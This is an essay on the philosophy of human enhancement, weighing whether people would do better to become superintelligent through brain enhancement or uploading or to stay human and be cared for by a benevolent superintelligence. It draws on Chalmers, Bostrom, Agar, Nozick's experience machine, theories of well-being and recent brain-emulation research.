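# Becoming Superintelligent Oneself or Being Served by a Superintelligence

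## Two ways of living with greater minds

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain of interest. None exists today, but philosophers and futurist writers have spent decades asking how people might live alongside one if it did not kill them. Two answers keep coming up. People could remain roughly as they are and let the superintelligence look after them by curing their diseases, running their economy and supplying almost anything they asked for. Or they could use the same technology to become superintelligent themselves. The choice revives old disputes in ethics about what makes a life go well and in metaphysics about what it takes for someone to survive a great change.

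Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, graded artificial intelligence by comparison with people. A human-level system is at least as intelligent as an average human, a system of the next grade is more intelligent than any human, and a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. For his argument, he measured intelligence only by behaviour, so a system could count as superintelligent whether or not it had any inner experience.

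His case for expecting such systems builds on the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, which could do the same. Chalmers broke the reasoning into three premises: engineers will reach human-level AI, systems above human level will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate efforts at prevention.

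If the argument holds, humans have four possible places in the resulting world, which Chalmers called extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group or the other inhabits a virtual world. Under inferiority, the two share a world and interact, with humans as the lesser party. Integration means, in his words, that "we become superintelligent systems ourselves". Chalmers arrived at integration by eliminating the other three. He ruled out extinction out of self-interest, and he thought many people would dislike isolation because it would mean ignoring progress elsewhere. He objected to inferiority because the machines would almost certainly run so much faster than people that the arrangement might be unworkable, and because it threatened to make human lives much less significant.

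Being served by greater minds is a benign form of inferiority, and Chalmers gave it one sentence. He allowed that inferiority might appeal more if the machines had human happiness as their greatest value, but he still thought it much preferable for people to be the machines' peers, and he said little about why. The complaint about speed is much weaker when the faster party is a servant, since few patients mind a doctor who reaches the diagnosis quickly, and a mind that fast could presumably wait for the people it serves. The complaint about significance is harder to answer, but it rests on a view of what gives a life significance that a contented beneficiary need not share.

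### How a person might grow

Chalmers saw two obvious routes to integration. One is to enhance the brain. The other is to emulate it on a computer and then enhance the emulation.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement radical when it raises abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is now possible for human beings, and moderate when it keeps them within or close to that range. A pill that gave an ordinary student the memory of a chess master would be moderate, while the power to hold every book in a national library in mind at once would be radical. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) describes an imagined person who goes from moderate to radical enhancement. At first she thinks more clearly, remembers names when she needs them and loses the ache in her knee, all within the natural human range, and she can still join in ordinary conversation. By her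 170th birthday she speaks a language for thoughts that unaugmented humans could not think. She has become what Bostrom calls a posthuman, a being with health, thought or emotion far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology.

Chalmers thought people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the machines in speed and capacity. Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. He described several ways of doing it. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them one by one until no original neuron is left. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact, most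 plausibly by using a scanner fine enough to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses (the junctions between them). In 2010, Chalmers saw no prospect of such a scanner in the near future.

A convincing imitation of someone would not be an upload. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may capture the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

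### Three questions that run together

People who debate whether to become superintelligent or be served by a superintelligence tend to confuse three questions: whether a greater mind's life is better than a human life, whether it would be good for a particular person, given where she starts, to acquire that life, and whether the resulting mind would still be her.

Bostrom defends two theses, that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us, and he notes that someone might accept one and reject the other. In the same way, a mother of three may agree that a solo yachtsman leads a finer life than hers and still deny that it would be good for her to take it up, because nearly everything she cares about is on shore. Both theses are modest. Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and he says only that most people now alive have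 some posthuman life open to them in principle that could be good for them.

Identity is a separate question. Suppose the yachting life is finer and would suit her, but the only way to bring it about is to replace her with another, happier woman. On the usual view, she gains nothing, because the benefit goes to the other woman.

The two ways of living raise different doubts. A person who stays human and accepts a superintelligence's care is still herself, at least to begin with, so the argument over service is almost entirely about whether the life is good enough. It is fairly easy to believe that integration leads to a splendid life. The doubts are about whether that life would suit a creature with human attachments, and whether anyone who chose integration would still exist to enjoy it.

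### What makes a life go well

Bostrom uses "the value of a life" to mean how good the life is for the person living it. He sets aside its effects on other people, as well as moral status, which he assumes humans and posthumans would share equally. Philosophers call this kind of value well-being, and their accounts of it fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. A hot bath is good for someone because of how it feels, and a promotion is good for her only because of the feelings it brings. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If she wants her son to thrive, his thriving is good for her even when she has no news of him. Objective-list theorists think that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and most lists include knowledge,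 achievement and friendship. On this view, a bright boy who only wants to watch television, and enjoys it, is still missing something if he never learns to read.

Theories of well-being disagree about a man who writes a novel and whose friends, out of kindness, falsely tell him that they have read it and loved it. None of them has opened it, and he never finds out. A hedonist will say that nothing has gone wrong for the man, since he is as pleased as real praise would have made him. A desire theorist will say that he is worse off because he wanted readers and has none. An objective-list theorist can add that he is mistaken about something central to his life and has achieved less than he believes.

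Much of the disagreement over service and growth comes from different theories of well-being. A hedonist has no reason in principle to prefer either and will favor whichever brings more pleasure. That may depend on how much pleasure a human brain can hold, because an attentive superintelligence would remove most of the other limits. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what each person wants. Somebody who wants good health and a warm house can get both from a capable servant, but somebody who wants to understand the deepest physics for herself cannot delegate the understanding, and her brain may not be capable of it. Enhancement would also change what she wants, which makes it unclear whose desires ought to count. The strongest case for growth comes from objective-list theories that give heavy weight to knowledge and achievement, though their lists usually also include friendship,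 which human-sized minds manage perfectly well.

Bostrom does not choose between the families. He thinks his position is consistent with a wide variety of theories of value, and he declines to assume that well-being depends only on a person's experiences.

### Two senses of "still me"

A man is on trial for a robbery committed thirty years ago. If he says that the police have arrested the wrong person, he is making a claim about numerical identity, which means being the same individual at two times. Exact likeness is not enough for numerical identity, since two new copies of a paperback can be exactly alike and still be two books. It isn't necessary either, since a battered copy is still the same book its owner bought. But the man might instead admit the robbery and say, "I was a different person then." He means that he can no longer fit the robber into the story by which he understands his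 own life. This self-understanding is his narrative identity.

Growth puts both numerical and narrative identity at risk, though not always together. Destructive uploading raises the question of numerical identity most directly, since it ends with a running program and no living brain. Enhancing a living brain may not raise that question, but it may still strain narrative identity if the person's human years come to seem like a half-remembered infancy.

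Chalmers argues that whether someone survives uploading depends first on whether the upload is conscious, and also on whether it is the same person. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can have experiences. If they are right, nobody survives consciously as an upload. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a suitably organised computer could be conscious. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He concedes that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but replies that nobody has any idea how neurons could be either, and that no known difference of principle favours neurons. Since this reply doesn't explain how either could be conscious, a cautious person might still prefer to keep her biological brain.

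### How far off both options are

Neither way of living is open to anyone yet. Work on brain emulation is still mostly on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) reports the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, covering a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

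A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working model needs, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only issued commands such as "turn left", which a pre-trained body model carried out. A few lines of script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar) would have produced much the same video. *The digital sphinx* produced similarly lifelike behaviour with a deliberately absurd brain model. *The cyborg fly* (2026) tested a fly's full wiring in a simulated body with engineered parts in place of muscles. Reflexes still worked, but coordinated movement needed artificial stand-ins.

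In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. They had largely guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which describes that work, predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project's feasibility is still in question.

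The forecasts of superintelligence that Chalmers collected vary widely, and some have already failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, but later dropped that estimate. The novelist Vernor Vinge put greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers himself said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100, and he framed his own argument in terms of centuries to be safe.

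Whether superintelligent machines or uploading comes first may matter more than when either arrives. If the machines come first, people will start out less intelligent than them, whatever they would have preferred, and could enhance themselves only afterwards, perhaps with help from machines that value human enhancement. Chalmers allowed for that sequence, but his first maxim for a good outcome was to build AI from human minds first, if possible. The earliest minds above human level would then be enhanced people.

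## Bostrom's case for growing into a posthuman

Chalmers never explained at length why people would be better off as the machines' peers than as their contented dependants. Bostrom's 2008 essay on becoming posthuman comes closer to giving a reason, because it is about how good an enhanced life would be for the person living it. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, calls Bostrom's defence of the claim that posthuman lives would be better than human ones the most articulate, but rejects it.

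Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being that greatly exceeds human limits in at least one of three "general central capacities": healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. By this definition, a woman who was still vigorous at 400 would be posthuman even if she had an ordinary mind.

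Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody will ever be able to create posthumans.
- Level 1: the attempt would be too dangerous, too expensive or too distracting.
- Level 2: posthumans would be bad for society, for instance because of inequality or conflict with ordinary humans.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- Level 4: posthuman lives might be as good or better, but it would still be bad for us to become posthuman.

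Bostrom answers only Levels 3 and 4, so someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose enhancement. Agar, for example, raises a concern that Bostrom's essay doesn't address. He expects healthy and well-off young people to refuse to join the first trials of life-extending treatments. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to take the risk.

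Bostrom also qualifies his claim that posthuman capacities are valuable. Money is valuable, but a man may be robbed and murdered for it. Similarly, Bostrom says only that posthuman capacities would normally make a life better, where "normally" means in a society of posthumans that suits its members about as well as present society suits humans. He does not predict such a society. His claim doesn't cover someone who became posthuman while all her friends chose to stay human and be looked after.

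### From a cured knee to a 170th birthday

In the essay, Bostrom imagines a person who begins with small improvements. She used to watch television for four hours a day, but now prefers to play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. Instead of spending her weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, she campaigns for political prisoners with new ones. At 170, she has invented new art forms and listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. She and her friends play a game, part dance and part comedy, that depends on faculties no human has.

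Bostrom uses the story to present posthuman life as the eventual result of a series of changes that most people would be glad to begin. He claims that the first changes improve the character's life by any reasonable criteria. He admits that it becomes hard to imagine anything concrete about her life after her 170th birthday.

Many of the early gains don't require her to become posthuman, though. A sufficiently good doctor could cure her knee, and a patient teacher could help her with the saxophone and the novel. The friends in the pub also drop out of the story, a loss that Bostrom presents as a gain. They might not agree that her life has improved by any reasonable criteria, and the day before her first treatment, she might not have either.

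### What people already pay for

Bostrom thinks his view is conservative, because people already spend heavily on all three capacities. They buy cars with air bags, and they want higher wages for dangerous work. Economists use those wages to estimate the "value of a statistical life." If 10,000 workers each want an extra $700 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they want $7 million for the one death expected among them. Bostrom cites an analysis of many such studies that found about the same value for American workers in their prime.

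People sound less enthusiastic when a pollster asks them. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when the same survey asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people treat the plain question as a mind game and give the answer that sounds wise. The wording may also explain some of the gap, since the plain question told people to go by their own expectations of old age, which for many would have been grim.

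He puts more trust in people who are already old, who can compare old age with youth from experience. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve.

Bostrom acknowledges that wanting to stay healthy isn't yet wanting to be posthuman, and the gap is wider for cognition. Nearly everyone would like a better memory for names, but perhaps each person wants to be only slightly cleverer, not enormously so. Bostrom replies that the most able people seem to want more ability at least as much as everyone else does. A gifted musician, for example, usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value for people who already have a lot of it, whereas an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. To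 take fame and money out of the comparison, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard as the rest. If every gain within the human range is worth having for its own sake, he thinks it would be strange for gains to become worthless just above the top of that range.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about health. Bostrom says that it rests on anecdote and personal observation, and he notes in a footnote that the causation could run the other way, with some people becoming very able because they wanted it so much to begin with. The people judging also lack experience of the alternative. A woman of eighty knows what being forty was like, but a born musician has never been tone-deaf, so she can't say from experience that her life is better than that of someone who doesn't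 care for music. Her desire for more music doesn't show that it is better either, since a keen gambler also wants more gambling.

Emotion is the hardest of the three to assess, and Bostrom concedes that it is difficult even to say what would count as an improvement. Most people would agree that relieving suicidal depression is one. Beyond that, he draws a comparison with young children, who can't understand romantic love and may find it silly. Adults may be similarly unable to understand feelings that no human brain can produce, in which case nobody alive can say how good those feelings would be.

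### The valley and the ridge

One of Bostrom's arguments doesn't depend on what people want now. Far more ways of living are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones, including longer lives, more possible thoughts and more kinds of feeling. Bostrom asks why anyone would suppose that all the best ways of living happen to be among those open to someone with human capacities.

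Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs to the top of the ridge and comes back with news of plains, lakes, forests and the sea. The villagers haven't explored any of it, but they could reasonably think that so much land must contain something of great value. In *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005), he makes the same point about Beethoven and Goethe. If they had lived in good health until today, they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached a maturity that nobody can now picture. He thinks the serious possibility of something precious is a reason to explore what posthuman life could be like.

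The size of SP supports less than it may seem to, because a larger space contains more bad possibilities as well as more good ones. It also matters whether an explorer can turn back. Someone whose tastes have changed along with her mind may no longer want to, even if her earlier self would have disliked the result.

Vaccari goes further and argues that the unknown cannot be a reason for anything. He has never been kite-surfing, he says, but he could sensibly agree to try it because he can state his reasons: it is safe, he likes flying, and it will probably be fun. He thinks nobody can do the same for posthumanity. That seems too strong for the changes we can already imagine, since "I would have another fifty healthy years with my wife" is at least as clear a reason as "I like flying". It is a fair criticism of the more distant changes, where Bostrom can only say that there may be art forms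 and emotions nobody can now conceive of. That possibility may be a good reason to explore, but it is a poor reason to give up what we already have.

Bostrom calls his argument defeasible, meaning that it stands unless some further fact or piece of reasoning overturns it. He gives the example of a critic finding a mistake in the thinking of very old people who judge that another year of perfect health would be good for them. He also accepts that becoming posthuman might not be worth wanting even if everyone wanted it.

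### Good but not necessary

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people, not that they need it to flourish. Learning Italian could also be very good for most people, and plenty of people flourish without learning it.

Bostrom comes closest to a stronger claim when he compares becoming posthuman to growing up. He writes that if humans usually matured into posthumans, people would see the failure to do so as a misfortune, just as they do when a child fails to develop normal adult capacities. But humans don't usually mature this way, so by his own comparison, staying human is not a misfortune now, though it might come to look like one if nearly everyone else had become posthuman.

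The essay also compares posthuman lives with human lives as they are today. Someone with a superintelligent servant would be choosing between a posthuman life and a human life much better than any now available, without illness, drudgery or money worries. Bostrom wasn't writing about that choice, and his strongest evidence doesn't help with it because it concerns healthspan, the capacity a servant could most easily provide. A superintelligence could stop a woman's body from ageing and leave her mind as it was. She would then be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but still rely on the superintelligence to cook her dinner and run her affairs. His argument favours growth over service only for cognition and the less familiar emotions, where his evidence is weakest.

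### Must a mind grow or repeat itself?

Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot really live forever, because it will eventually look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, where he writes that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless mental growth continued.

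In the mathematical version of this thought, a machine with a fixed memory has a limited number of possible states. If nothing from outside affects it, and each state determines the next, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence forever. But a memory of only 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because a brain has vastly more than that, and people constantly take in new things from outside, nobody needs to fear exact repetition on any timescale that matters.

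Vinge must have had something looser in mind. A man who lived for 100,000 years with an ordinary brain could remember only so much, so he would forget his first marriage to make room for memories of his fortieth. He would read *Middlemarch* with delight, forget it, and a few centuries later read it with delight again. An observer with a longer memory might well describe his life as a loop.

Vinge's worry differs from the better-known one raised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably tedious. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports a reply by Richard Momeyer, who said that the world is too varied to exhaust, that repetition often doesn't bore people, and that appetites renew themselves, such as those for food and sex. For these reasons the man with *Middlemarch* need not be bored, and his forgetting makes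 boredom even less likely. A hedonist would find nothing wrong with his life, but someone who thinks the later parts of a good life have to build on earlier ones would find a good deal wrong with it, and growth would be one way to fix this.

Vinge's claim applies only to someone who wants to live for a very long time and keep building on her earlier experience. It gives someone who would be happy with 120 years no reason to grow, and perhaps the same is true of someone who would like 500. If a person wants to live forever and keep everything, even very slow growth would eventually take her mind past the human range.

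### A duty to improve

Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, has argued that people have a duty to grow. First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009) quotes his definition of transhumanism as the thesis that people can and ought to use technology to improve human biology, to become smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous, to the point of creating posthumans. His IAI TV profile, *Mark Alan Walker*, describes him as a consequentialist who holds that humans have a responsibility to perfect themselves in morality and virtue. Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, groups him with Bostrom among writers who want humanity to turn itself into what would in effect be a higher species. Bostrom's emphasis differs from Walker's in his 2008 essay, which says that growth could be good for people, although in *Transhumanist Values* he too wrote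 that they ought to pursue it.

Walker's position is a form of perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing certain excellences to a high degree. Aristotle, for example, took human beings to be rational animals whose good lies in developing and exercising reason. Bostrom points out that a posthuman could do that at least as well as a human, so on Aristotle's view it would be good for people to become posthumans with suitably greater minds. If virtue matters too, more of it should also be better. A person who could have grown but chose to be waited on would then resemble a gifted pianist who never practises, and who might be perfectly happy but would still be wasting her talent.

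But perfectionists usually tie a creature's good to the kind of creature it is. *Prudential Perfectionism* states the theory as "the good for an x is flourishing as an x". A cat does well if it plays and hunts birds, while its owner does well if her projects succeed and she has people she loves. The theory explains this difference, but it also implies that nobody flourishes as a human by turning into something else.

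Bostrom discusses a similar objection about plants, that a clover would gain nothing by growing into a rhododendron because a thriving clover thrives just as much. He answers that plants have interests only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding, whereas people are literally interested in things. He adds that having a role doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. A farmer should look after her crops while she is a farmer, but it doesn't follow that she should go on farming. This is a good answer to the claim that growth could never benefit a human, but it doesn't help Walker much, because it weakens the connection between what a creature is and what is good for it. If a person's good depends largely on what she cares about, and she cares about her garden and her grandchildren, she may have no use for a larger mind.

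Virtue is also an odd reason to want superintelligence. Some very clever people are cruel, and a hospice nurse of ordinary intelligence can be about as kind, honest and brave as anyone could ask. She might benefit from a steadier temper, but that would take a moderate enhancement at most.

The duty itself also needs a justification. Blackford objects to Ted Chu's 2014 claim that humanity should serve a cosmic purpose by creating beings far beyond itself. He sees no reason why anyone must adopt such a goal unless it serves, at least indirectly, values they already have. A general duty to perfect oneself faces the same objection. According to First Things, Walker also argues that transhumanism is civilisation's best bet for survival. That would be a strong reason today, but a much weaker one for people whom a benevolent superintelligence was already keeping safe.

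### Agar and the goods people start with

Nicholas Agar doubts that radical enhancement would be good for people even on their own terms. *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) summarises his book *Humanity's End*, in which he defends species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He therefore wants people to judge enhancements by human standards, a policy he calls the anthropocentric ideal. Under the alternative, which he calls the objective ideal, people measure how far an enhancement raises a capacity and count a larger increase as better.

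The two ideals lead to different judgments of a person who could run a marathon in fifteen minutes. By the objective ideal, her speed is a splendid enhancement, but by human standards it may be worth rather little, because much of what people value in a marathon is the struggle of a body like theirs over a distance that is hard for it. Agar uses "veridical engagement" to mean, roughly, the ability to imagine accurately what another person's activity is like for her. A weekend jogger has some of this with an Olympic champion, but he would have very little with the fifteen-minute runner, and she might soon have little with him.

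Agar makes a similar point about chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had 700,000 games in its memory and could evaluate 200 million positions per second. Someone with the same powers on a chip in her brain could play Deep Blue on equal terms. But she would miss Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years, and Agar thinks there would be no point in the game if every player had the chip.

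The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* replies that people brilliant enough to be bored by today's problems would presumably be brilliant enough to find harder ones. Bostrom says much the same, and adds that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. The remark about harder problems is probably true, but it only addresses the fear that enhanced people will have nothing to do. Agar fears that they will lose what they have now, which new problems wouldn't restore.

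The folk song does answer the worry, but the change it describes is small, because the lover of Schoenberg still has human ears. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar and offers a comparison with a bigger gap. Humans share some kinds of relationship with chimpanzees, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or eating ants off a stick. Yet no human was ever a chimpanzee, so nobody has memories of grooming that might preserve the pleasure. A father building a sandcastle with his daughter falls between these two cases. He was once a child and still enjoys the building, but mostly because she is there, and he doesn't build sandcastles alone.

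### Chafing at human limits

Agar and Bostrom had argued about this before either of Agar's books on radical enhancement appeared. Agar had asked why people should defer to the values of posthumans, when nobody thinks they should adopt canine values because dogs have a far better sense of smell. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Hughes and Bostrom (2007) each answered him with a letter. Bostrom agreed that there is no general reason to defer, since a posthuman could be brilliant and morally corrupt. But he argued that people who examine the values they already have will find some that only posthuman capacities could fully satisfy. Agar himself counted the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value. Bostrom wrote that avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy, and that life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years if lethal diseases disappeared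 while other causes of death stayed the same.

He also relied on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Posthuman goods might then be values for people now, even though no one can yet appreciate them. But perfect acquaintance with a posthuman good might require a posthuman mind, and Agar would reply that such a mind's wants are not evidence of what a human values.

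Blackford's argument doesn't depend on Lewis's theory. He accepts Agar's starting point, that no values have authority over people regardless of what they care about, but argues that it doesn't support Agar's conclusion. Human values vary a great deal between cultures and individuals, and he doubts that everyone shares a rich set of them. If there is such a set, it may well include a dislike of human limits. Samuel Scheffler thinks that people should embrace their mortality, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked him why they shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Blackford takes up this question and thinks that humans may chafe by nature. He says that people's standards can come from human nature without requiring them to leave human nature alone.

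He is right about that, and it removes most of the support that Agar's argument got from the word "species". Agar defines a species as a population whose members can interbreed, and he thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding. Blackford finds this questionable and points out that Agar's main worries don't depend on it. For example, a woman who never aged could have children with an ordinary man and still grow away from her friends.

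But Blackford's reply leaves the worry about loss largely unanswered. Agar already accepted that humans want longer lives and greater abilities. He worried that enhancement would promote some human values at the expense of others, and people's frustration with their limits is only one consideration to weigh against that loss. Blackford partly shares Agar's concern. He assumes that everyone values present social bonds and the ready sympathy that supports them, says that enhancement should not undermine either, and recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with pauses to take stock.

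In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies describes a milder position that fits Agar's examples better than outright rejection. An evaluative conservative gives some preference to the values in her present way of life, even when a different way of life would bring significant goods. Many people feel this way about a house they have lived in for thirty years. They may still sell it, but not just to get a slightly larger kitchen.

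How much the preference should weigh depends on which capacity is growing. Extra years of health threaten very few of the goods that people start with, and give people more time to enjoy them. Agar predicts that people who never aged would become terrified of accidents, but the reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* notes that the young, who have the most years to lose, already take the most risks. A great increase in intelligence is more threatening, because many human pleasures, including chess and most conversation, depend on finding things about as hard as one's friends do.

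People care about such pleasures to different degrees, so their reasons to grow differ. A chess player who loves the struggle has a good reason to refuse the chip, while her sister, who has spent twenty years trying and failing to understand quantum gravity, may have an equally good reason to accept it.

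## Nozick's machines and Banks's Culture: is being served enough?

The chess player who refuses the chip keeps her human mind. If a benevolent superintelligence also looks after her, she need never earn a living, fill in a tax return or worry that a lump is cancer. It isn't obvious what such a life would lack. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar question in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he imagined machines that could supply people's experiences, characters and accomplishments.

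### Three machines

The passage reprinted as *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a woman floating in a tank. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, and while she is in the tank she believes they are real. If nothing matters in a life except how it feels from the inside, she ought to get in and stay in, but Nozick thought his readers would not want to do so themselves.

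Nozick gave several reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but he thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years has no character at all, and is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Many people also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up.

Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what the tank leaves out. A transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remained herself. A result machine would produce any result in the world that she would have produced, and would add her contribution to anything she would have done with others. It would make the dinghy she would have built, for example, or do her share of the digging for a pond she would have dug with her neighbours.

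These last two machines roughly match the two ways of living with greater minds. The transformation machine offers growth, while the result machine serves its owner, but only by producing what she could have produced herself. A superintelligence could build her a far better boat than she could, or build one for a man who has never held a saw.

Nozick was most disturbed that the machines would live people's lives for them. He wrote that perhaps people want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality", which no machine can do for them. He didn't develop the point, and most of his reasons against the tank have little force against the result machine. Its owner still has a character, and she is in touch with real things, since her dinghy floats on a real lake with her real friends aboard. Only the objection that people want to do things themselves still applies, so anyone who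 rejects a served life because she would refuse the tank has to rely on that objection.

### Wanting a boat and wanting to build one

A hedonist would judge the result machine by how much pleasure the woman gets with and without it. Building a dinghy herself would bring some satisfying afternoons, but also splinters and two frustrating weeks on the rudder. On this view, she should switch the machine off for that project only if she would enjoy the whole experience more than whatever she would do instead. If she leaves it on, she will miss out on the pride of having built the boat, but she may find something else that pleases her as much.

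A desire theorist would ask what she wanted. If she wanted a boat, she has one, but if she wanted to build a boat, the machine can't do that for her. Many ordinary desires are like this, such as wanting to bring up your own children, run a marathon, or be the one who breaks bad news to a friend. Desire theory therefore gives good protection to people who care about doing things themselves.

It offers no objection to the life of a man who doesn't. If he cares only about results, the machine gives him nearly everything he wants, even if he never does anything himself again. A similar difficulty arises with the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a minority of people would like to plug in, and that standard desire theory implies their lives would go better inside. Most philosophers have supposed that Nozick's case threatens hedonism but not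 desire theories, but Bramble (2016) doubts this in *The Experience Machine*.

On an objective-list theory, the owner of a result machine can keep her friendships and continue learning, but she loses most of her achievements. An achievement is normally something a person did with some skill or effort, so a result the machine produced at her request doesn't count. How much worse this makes her life depends on how much weight achievement has on the list and whether she uses her free time for other goods on the list.

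Nozick later moved in this direction. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that a connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that it includes changing the world and making new things in it. He also argued that the direction of a life counts. Suppose two people enjoy the same total happiness, but one grows steadily happier while the other grows less happy. Nozick thought most people would prefer the first life, and would even give up some happiness to have it. This may slightly favour growth, since a perfectly served life might reach its peak at once and stay there. But a thoughtful servant could hold back some pleasures so that each decade was better than the last, without any increase in the woman's abilities.

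It also matters how much the machine does. Few people feel that a washing machine is living their life for them, though it produces the same result as washing by hand. Nozick's worry becomes serious only when machines take over things a person cares about doing. A sensible owner could use the machine for laundry and build the dinghy by hand, knowing that the machine could supply a better one. That knowledge would spoil the work for some people, but others already knit jumpers they could buy more cheaply.

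### What people choose when researchers ask

Philosophers assumed for decades that people would refuse to enter the tank before anyone tested this properly. When Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original version to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had tried to rule that out by letting everyone plug in.

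De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking students to imagine they were already in the machine. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program because of a mistake, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave groups of about 24 students different accounts of the real life waiting for them. Of those told it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, as did 50% of those told it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

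De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People prefer to stay where they believe or imagine they already live, whether in reality or in a machine. If he is right, the refusals that Nozick expected are poor evidence that anyone values reality for itself. De Brigard still holds this view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) he adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

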